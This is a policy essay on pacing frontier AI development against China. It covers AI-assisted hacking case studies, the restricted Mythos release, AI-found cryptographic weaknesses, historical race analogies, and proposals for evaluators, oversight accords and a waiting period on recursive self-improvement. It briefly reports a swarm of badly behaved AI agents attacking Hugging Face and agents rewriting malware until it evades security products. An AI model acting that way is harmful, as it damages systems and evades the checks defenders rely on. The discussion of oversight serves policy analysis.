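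Faster frontier development can give defenders more time with a new model before malicious actors get a comparable one. This helps with preparation that requires the model, such as a programmer's search for unknown software flaws. But installing updates, screening DNA orders and replacing old encryption don't require a frontier model. People can start that work today, and a faster frontier usually leaves them less time to finish it.

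Chinese companies largely determine when the interval ends, because they release the strongest open-weight models. That makes China a possible partner against criminals as well as a rival. American and Chinese experts who meet through Brookings and Tsinghua University have considered whether their governments could work together against misuse by non-state groups.

### Misuse of the leaders' own models

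Some malicious actors misuse closed models rather than wait for open-weight ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, and focuses on the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

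A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Defenders used to slow groups like this by learning to recognise their tools, but this group may now be able to rewrite its tools at least as fast as defenders can learn to recognise them.

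Other attackers had far fewer resources. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had AI agents search for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of their projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A criminal group used agents to steal login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A single French-speaking activist broke into the websites of European political organisations, using AI access stolen from other customers. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed much of the gap between state hackers and individuals. WDBO reports that someone also asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

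Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards probably helped, but criminals had only about two months with Fable 5 before the study ended, because it was released to the public on 9 June and the government's export ban made it unavailable for most of that month. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects, and it has an interest in showing that it detects a lot.

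These cases are evidence that each advance at the frontier can help attackers months before open models catch up. Slowing American companies wouldn't remove all of that help, because a criminal whom Anthropic bans can switch to an open model that is months behind but unmonitored. The leaders' products add harm only to the extent that criminals can do more with Claude than with the best open model. Companies can reduce that added harm by monitoring use well and by keeping the most dangerous abilities away from ordinary customers.

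A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. Every attempt failed. A company that reserves a strong model for defenders should expect more such attacks.

### The restricted release of Mythos

A restricted release can give defenders more time without speeding up the development of dangerous open-weight models, because open-weight developers can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and shared through Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June it began adding about 150 more. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which blocks requests for help with hacking infrastructure and with sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases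 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that government and private testers spent thousands of hours on the two models before the launch without finding one trick that defeated all the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an early update from 22 May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in one month. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

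Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Far fewer of those flaws had reached the end of the process:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | By 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Number that experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Number that experts confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Number that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
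| Number that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on without checking because maintainers wanted them at once. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the flaws they knew about. That share was bound to rise, since many reports were only a few weeks old and a fix takes two weeks on average. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Aspen Digital concludes that the constraint is now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

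A stronger model would have made the queue longer. Companies repairing their own code, by contrast, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They had paid staff and didn't have to go through volunteers. For open-source software, funding maintainers would probably have done more good than another month of progress in frontier models. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place in organisations generally.

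Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so attackers can study the change and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mythos Preview therefore helped Firefox users only if their updates arrived before someone attacked them this way.

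In an October post, Amodei said that Anthropic had held a model back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). He was answering Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and had accused the company of caring mainly about winning. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that waiting probably used up a good part of a lead of several months, and that many companies strengthened their systems in the meantime.

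Defenders had the model to themselves for less than the four months, which include the six weeks before the launch when only Anthropic's employees had it. The first partners had it for nine weeks before the public release, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had it for only one week. Still, the public release didn't end the defenders' advantage, because Fable 5 refuses the requests that attackers most want to make.

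It is also hard to say how much Anthropic sacrificed. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too, since the company was already rationing its existing services. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, saw "elements of a publicity stunt" and argued that a company whose model beats its competitors' has little to lose by waiting. Waiting still cost Anthropic business if rivals won customers during those months. As with any hold, Anthropic gave up part of its lead in the market but probably little of its lead in capability.

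Being ahead did let Anthropic choose who would use the model first, which was most useful while no one else offered the same ability. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same April and counted both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, although Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview well ahead at writing attacks. CAISI found the open model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. But by October GLM-5.3 could write Firefox attacks from published fixes, so defenders had months, not years, to act on what Mythos Preview found.

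### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A powerful quantum computer could solve them, so governments and companies have been moving for years to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. In 2026, AI turned out to threaten some of the older methods too.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic published the details because no system in use was at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to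 become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods and AI could expose the bad ones before anyone depended on them.

The next findings concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected attacks to improve. The next day, Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

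On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained the source of the warning in a joint statement. They said that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own change of encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

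This is the best example so far of speed helping defenders. The flaws already existed, so a foreign laboratory or a criminal group could in principle have found them first. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies made such findings within months of each other, which suggests that others will follow. But the companies didn't disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses, and both had unreleased frontier models that criminals lack.

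The response depended less on AI than on work that cryptographers had begun years earlier. Because they had prepared for quantum computers, replacements already existed when the weaknesses came to light. Organisations could have finished switching without a frontier model, but many hadn't, and slower frontier development would have given them a later deadline. Britain plans to move its most important services by 2031 and everything else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. British officials consider the timetable sufficient, and 70% of the country's internet traffic already has the new protection. But 2031 is more than four years away, and open models have been matching frontier models' hacking skills within about six months. The comparison is rough, because tests of hacking don't measure a model's ability to make mathematical discoveries,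 and the public doesn't know how much computing power an attack would take.

Secrecy gives organisations time to change their encryption, but makes it hard for them to judge how urgent the change is. After a private briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised everyone to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. A warning like that makes organisations act, but it also tells attackers where to look. Because the companies did not disclose the discovery dates, outsiders can't work out how long defenders had before the public heard.

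Both companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards won't apply to an open-weight model that gains the same ability. New encryption also won't protect messages sent before the switch, because anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic can keep it until a way to decrypt it spreads.

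## How the argument has been used before

The speed argument depends on a forecast of what a rival will do. Before Chinese AI became a concern, American officials made similar forecasts about Germany and the Soviet Union, and declassified records now show how accurate those forecasts were.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had watched the tests and knew a good deal about the rocket, but they had almost no evidence of how many the Soviets were building. That December they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 in service by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file of papers by the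 intelligence officer Howard Stoertz. The estimates then fell:

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140 to 200 |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly, without the Air Force | 10 to 25 |

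Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviets had deployed only two by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

The analysts mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared that with how many the Americans planned to build. But Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. Because the analysts couldn't see most of the Soviet Union, they reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile bases didn't mean there weren't any. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of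 missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat. But the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, also gave estimates about 12 times too high. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, saying that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". Day rejects the story that officials had kept Kennedy uninformed, though the official estimates were still far too high.

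Spy satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The Air Force's intelligence chief still put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) includes his dissent.

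People who write about China are mistaken when they assume it will do everything it can to win the AI race. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy H200 chips is evidence against that assumption.

However, the lead in AI is easier to measure than the missile gap was. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, so careful estimates of the lead differ by months, whereas the 1957 estimate of Soviet missiles was more than 100 times too high. Those tests show that Chinese companies are close behind. The missile scare was also mainly an argument for building more weapons, not for removing safety rules. And the Soviet threat to Europe was real. The September 1961 estimate confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of NATO targets there.

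### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then fighting Germany alongside the United States. Rotblat wrote this some 40 years later and doesn't vouch for the exact words.

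In November 1944 an American mission searching for German atomic secrets reached Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that documents there proved Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the mission was not certain until the spring of 1945, when it had advanced far enough into Germany. The Americans tested their first bomb that July.

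Rotblat asked to leave once he was convinced that Germany had given up its bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland. Other scientists had also joined mainly because of Germany, but stayed. They most often told him they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

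A project can begin because of a rival and continue for other reasons after the rival drops out. The same could happen with AI. If every Chinese developer stopped work tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing for customers and investors, so an agreement with Beijing wouldn't be enough to slow them down.

Nobody has found that China is giving up on AI, though, and the United States in 1944 did have another rival in the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb programme. On 24 August 1949, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one five days later. Houghton points out in a dissertation that American intelligence had been right about Germany but was then wrong about the Soviet Union by almost four years. But the American project had also helped the Soviets, whose first bomb closely followed an American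 design that spies had passed to Moscow.

### California's SB 1047

Technology companies warned about China before they had frontier models to protect. Abiri recounts that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Amodei made a similar argument in July 2023, telling senators that a pause in American AI development would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values".

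In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have made them liable for certain severe harms, such as the use of a model to release a biological weapon. OpenAI opposed it and said that such laws should be left to Congress, according to a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times. In an open letter, AI entrepreneurs and researchers called the bill "catastrophic" for innovation and said it would let "places like China take the lead". Thorbecke replied that China was advancing quickly under much heavier rules.

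Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, which could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that doesn't create the same liability. Nobody can check the letter's prediction, because SB 1047 never took effect and the record of SB 53 provides little evidence of the harm SB 1047 would have done.

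OpenAI's preference for Congress also looks different given what it asked for next. In March 2025 it told the White House that state AI laws could weaken national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. In its submission, it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A year later Congress still hadn't passed any law specifically on such models, according to Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026). The post adds that the companies were still supervised, because they kept national security officials informed of their progress, which it calls "off the books" regulation, and remained subject to older liability laws.

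### The campaign for a moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument that the United States was in a race with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

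The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1. On 20 November Republicans in Congress tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). That attempt failed too. In December Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't repeal state laws by order. States kept passing AI laws, and Illinois approved a bill on frontier models in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

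The lobbyists had a reasonable point about the burden of 50 different sets of rules, but a single federal law would also have solved that problem. The House bill would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Since most of those state rules concern finished products, blocking them would have done little to keep American frontier models ahead.

### What deregulation is supposed to deliver

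Abiri, who teaches at a Peking University law school, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either country win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines three assumptions behind deregulation: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules cause serious delays, and that being first makes a country safer.

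Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But gaps in scores shrink as tests become easy, and Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead has averaged seven months. Abiri is right that any particular ability reaches the follower within months, but the leader has kept producing new ones, so the lead has lasted for years.

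Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up rather than delay them, but some of the evidence is weak. Firms that completed a trial scheme run by Britain's financial regulator attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but another study that Abiri cites put the scheme's effect on funding at 15%. The gap suggests that the scheme mostly picked firms investors already liked. Abiri also offers a survey as early evidence about AI rules, but it was about digital assets. Abiri concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

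A better example is the Food and Drug Administration, whose median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012. Abiri attributes the drop to fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and better funding. Much of a rule's delay therefore depends on the people who run it. But 9.9 months is longer than America's average lead in AI. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, waited about six months for approval of its ERNIE chatbot, although most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks. Reviews this long would erase the lead only if they delayed training as well as release.

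Abiri's security argument is the strongest. It follows a timetable Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, which runs from hacking and misinformation to biological weapons and then to AI that nobody controls. American models can cause all of these harms, so being ahead of China doesn't remove them, and dropping safeguards such as testing or checks on DNA orders makes them more likely. But these safeguards take little time away from research. Against a long halt to training, supporters of speed can argue that giving up the lead would create its own dangers.

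The title refers to a loop in which each country loosens its rules because it fears the other. China has done some of this. Its 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and political controls. So Chinese regulators respond to worries about speed, though their rules remain stricter than America's.

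Arbel and Tokson see a similar loop in talk of a race. When one government announces a race and invests accordingly, the other sees a threat and does the same, which seems to prove the first government right. They also doubt that the first company to build a better model can keep its customers, because people switch easily to models that cost less or suit them better. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but object that politicians treat this modest benefit as if it outweighed everything else, when the government weighs costs against benefits for medicines, cars and power plants.

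### No lead is ever enough

Abiri sums up the policy as "win first, tidy up later". No one has answered Qian's question of how large a lead would be enough, and people seem to make the argument whatever the estimated lead. David Sacks has made it both when he put the lead at six to nine months and when he said that a Chinese model had caught up with the American models on sale.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, argues that even some writers who believe AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people, and who want targeted rules, oppose each actual bill. Salib makes this criticism despite being generally sceptical of AI regulation.

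Supporters of speed can reply that there is no natural point at which to stop extending a lead, because each extra month has some value. That position is sensible, but it implies that some reduction in accident risk would justify a month of delay, and those who hold it should be able to say how large a reduction.

Critics also accuse officials of not believing their own warnings. The US government cites competition with China as a reason to avoid safety rules, but it has approved sales of advanced chips to China, which could shorten the American lead far more than testing would. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". China's binding rules on generative AI had already been in force for more than a year. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an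 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls the Chinese threat a pretext because Trump and Xi achieved little on AI when they met. That is weak evidence, since governments often fail to agree about dangers they take seriously.

The charge of inconsistency is a criticism of the officials more than of the argument, since it would not apply to someone who opposed both chip sales and safety rules. Some of the officials may believe, as Nvidia does, that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology.

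### In the argument's defence

A company that profits from an argument can still be right. OpenAI had a commercial reason to warn that China wanted to overtake the United States, but there is independent evidence that China's leaders want to be first. In 2018 Xi told senior officials to take the "high ground" in the most important AI technologies. Abiri's post at a Chinese university is likewise no reason to reject the article's evidence. The Air Force's record suggests looking for a measurement that the interested party doesn't control. Satellites provided one for missiles, and outside testing provides one for AI models, at least after release.

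Fear of a rival has also been justified. The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb proved exaggerated because Germany had abandoned its effort to build one, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, earlier than US intelligence had expected. Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, so the missile gap alone is no reason to discount warnings about China. It is a reason to ask whether those warnings rest on evidence of what China is doing or on guesses about what it could do.

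The remaining defence is that rules are hard to undo. Congress might never repeal a bad law, and even if it did, the lead lost to that law might not come back. But how hard a rule is to undo depends on its form. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, while Dodd-Frank, an act of Congress, has lasted for more than 15 years. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would also have been an act of Congress, and states that found a serious danger in 2027 would have had to wait until 2035 to regulate it or persuade Congress to repeal the moratorium.

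## Rules designed to fit within the lead

People who take a middle position in the dispute over pacing want democratic developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but by less than their lead over China, so that they stay ahead. They don't have to settle how bad a Chinese victory would be, because they intend to prevent one. But they do need to know how many months each rule would delay developers, and whether the delay would recur with every new model.

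In essays published in September and November 2026, Dario Amodei set out the most detailed proposal for rules that fit within the lead. His competitors would have to obey these rules, so it matters which of the rules would also burden his own company, Anthropic.

### The September plan

Amodei proposed three steps, each of which needs more parties to agree than the one before:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside large banks in the same way.
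2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators use up almost none of the lead, because they do their work while the company continues its own. Amodei put them first because, without them, nobody can check whether a promise to slow down is being kept. He doesn't insist on the order of the steps, and expects some to be much harder than others.

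He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other people who have studied the incident may judge the risk differently. But if his forecast is right, Chinese developers seven months behind would be able to build such a swarm 13 to 19 months after he wrote, and even a careful American industry would have to defend itself against it.

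The American lead is also too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. He says a coordinated strategy could provide that time without sacrificing the lead, but with a lead of about seven months, the plan's first two steps can add a few months at most. The rest has to come from China slowing down, voluntarily or not.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, Amodei listed five things a law on frontier AI should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He presents them as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override the states, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

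The first three resemble duties that state laws already impose or that companies have accepted voluntarily, and they take little time. The speed limit is new. Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a model building its successor without any human involvement. He thinks that today's models can't do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should try it. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company could use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which engineers push into a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction steady.

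Some arithmetic supports the comparison. Suppose that each new model speeds up research by 20% once it starts helping. If every model must wait 90 days before helping with its successor, improvements can build on one another at most four times a year, so research would be at most 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as fast after a year. With a 14-day wait, improvements could build on one another up to 26 times, and research could be up to 1.2²⁶, or more than 100, times as fast. No company can currently train 26 frontier models a year, so training time is a tighter limit than a 14-day wait. As companies learned to produce models faster, a 90-day wait would start to limit them much earlier than a 14-day wait would.

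Anthropic's earlier lobbying was more cautious. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the passage on state laws. Such a court test would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would work poorly for a waiting period, which is meant to start before anyone has found a danger.

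### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the rule. Any newly trained model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before it works on making future models more capable, though it may do safety and security work immediately. In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, in The Straits Times), Amodei said the wait might grow over time and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next.

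Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. The company says no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready by January. It has also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at spotting misuse.

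By its own account, Anthropic used some of the time well. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway. Still, companies that ask for more time should publish figures like this, because a delay doesn't improve safety if nobody uses it.

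Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. A company that slows down alone therefore loses ground to its American rivals well before the United States loses ground to China. Google has not slowed down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

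*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened, since outsiders saw neither the original date nor the plan behind it. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and where to draw the line between capability research, which the 14-day rule covers, and safety research, which the rule exempts. That line is easy to blur, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

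Two things make the claim easier to believe. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share sale, Anthropic had already disclosed that it was delaying a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft. A false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. Also in October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR could check the 14-day rule if Anthropic let it see which models researchers were using and for what.

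Tech Trenches also notes that some releases weren't delayed. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The prospectus had described the delay as a risk to investors, the essay described it as leadership on safety, and both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but a large index was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of pacing.

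METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would without it, so giving up all such help would delay the company by nearly six months a year. Anthropic has given up only the newest model's help, for two weeks at a time, which delays it far less.

### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary route, the accord on "super intelligence" (the president's preferred name for AI) that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The signatories promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

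- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, and keep it from hacking systems by accident
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and prescribes no method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

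None of this limits the speed of AI development, but the accord's outside auditors are close to Amodei's first step, and he has welcomed the accord for that reason. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. If Congress ever passes a waiting period, a definition like that could decide which models it covers.

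### Agreements between competitors

Amodei's second step faces a legal obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, has banned agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. A pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google not to start any large training run before a given date would make customers wait longer for better models and spare the companies some of the cost of competing.

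Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private group couldn't overrule that decision just because it thought competition was unsafe. AI companies that cited safety to defend limits on competition would be making almost the same argument as the society.

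They have several ways round the problem:

- Congress can order the delay. A company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors, and the courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it means to challenge a planned agreement. Its answer wouldn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing.
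- Each company can slow down on its own, announce it, and hope that the others follow. Anthropic is doing this now, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face incident.
- Companies can share safety findings and testing methods without agreeing on dates, which carries much less legal risk. The accord's regular meetings could serve for this.

A law is the cleanest of these options and the only one that binds a company that doesn't want to slow down, so antitrust is an argument for regulation. Politicians who tell the companies to solve the problem themselves, as David Sacks did when he said that frightened companies should just slow down, are recommending the one form of slowdown that the companies can't legally arrange together.

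### Adding up the delays

An assumed seven-month lead over China can be compared with three delays of the kinds under discussion. The first is 30 days of government access, the most that the June executive order allows for. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials discussed the details of that scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. The second is a 90-day wait before a model helps with research, the longest in Amodei's range. The third is a six-week delay in training, like Anthropic's.

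If each delay starts when the last one ends, they add up to

30 + 90 + 42 = 162 days, or about 5.3 months

which leaves 1.7 months of the lead. If they all run at once, the longest sets the total, which is 90 days or three months, and four months are left.

Most of the required waiting periods can overlap. Government testers can examine a model before the company uses it in research, while engineers improve the company's security. A law would only have to start all the periods on the day a company finishes training a model, which would save more than two months.

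The margin matters because nobody knows the exact size of the lead. If it is four months, delays in sequence would put China ahead by more than a month, while overlapping delays would leave the United States just in front. A ten-month lead would leave room for either. After meeting Xi in September, Trump claimed a lead of a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If he is right, all three delays in sequence would use up less than half of the lead, so by his own figure the United States would have room to slow down.

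These totals assume that the leader makes no progress during a delay, that each delay happens once, and that China isn't affected. Changing these assumptions changes the result substantially, in either direction.

| Assumption | Time the leader loses | What is left of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Delays one after another | 5.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Delays all at once | 3.0 months | 4.0 months |
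| All at once, for two models in a row | 5.9 months | 1.1 months |
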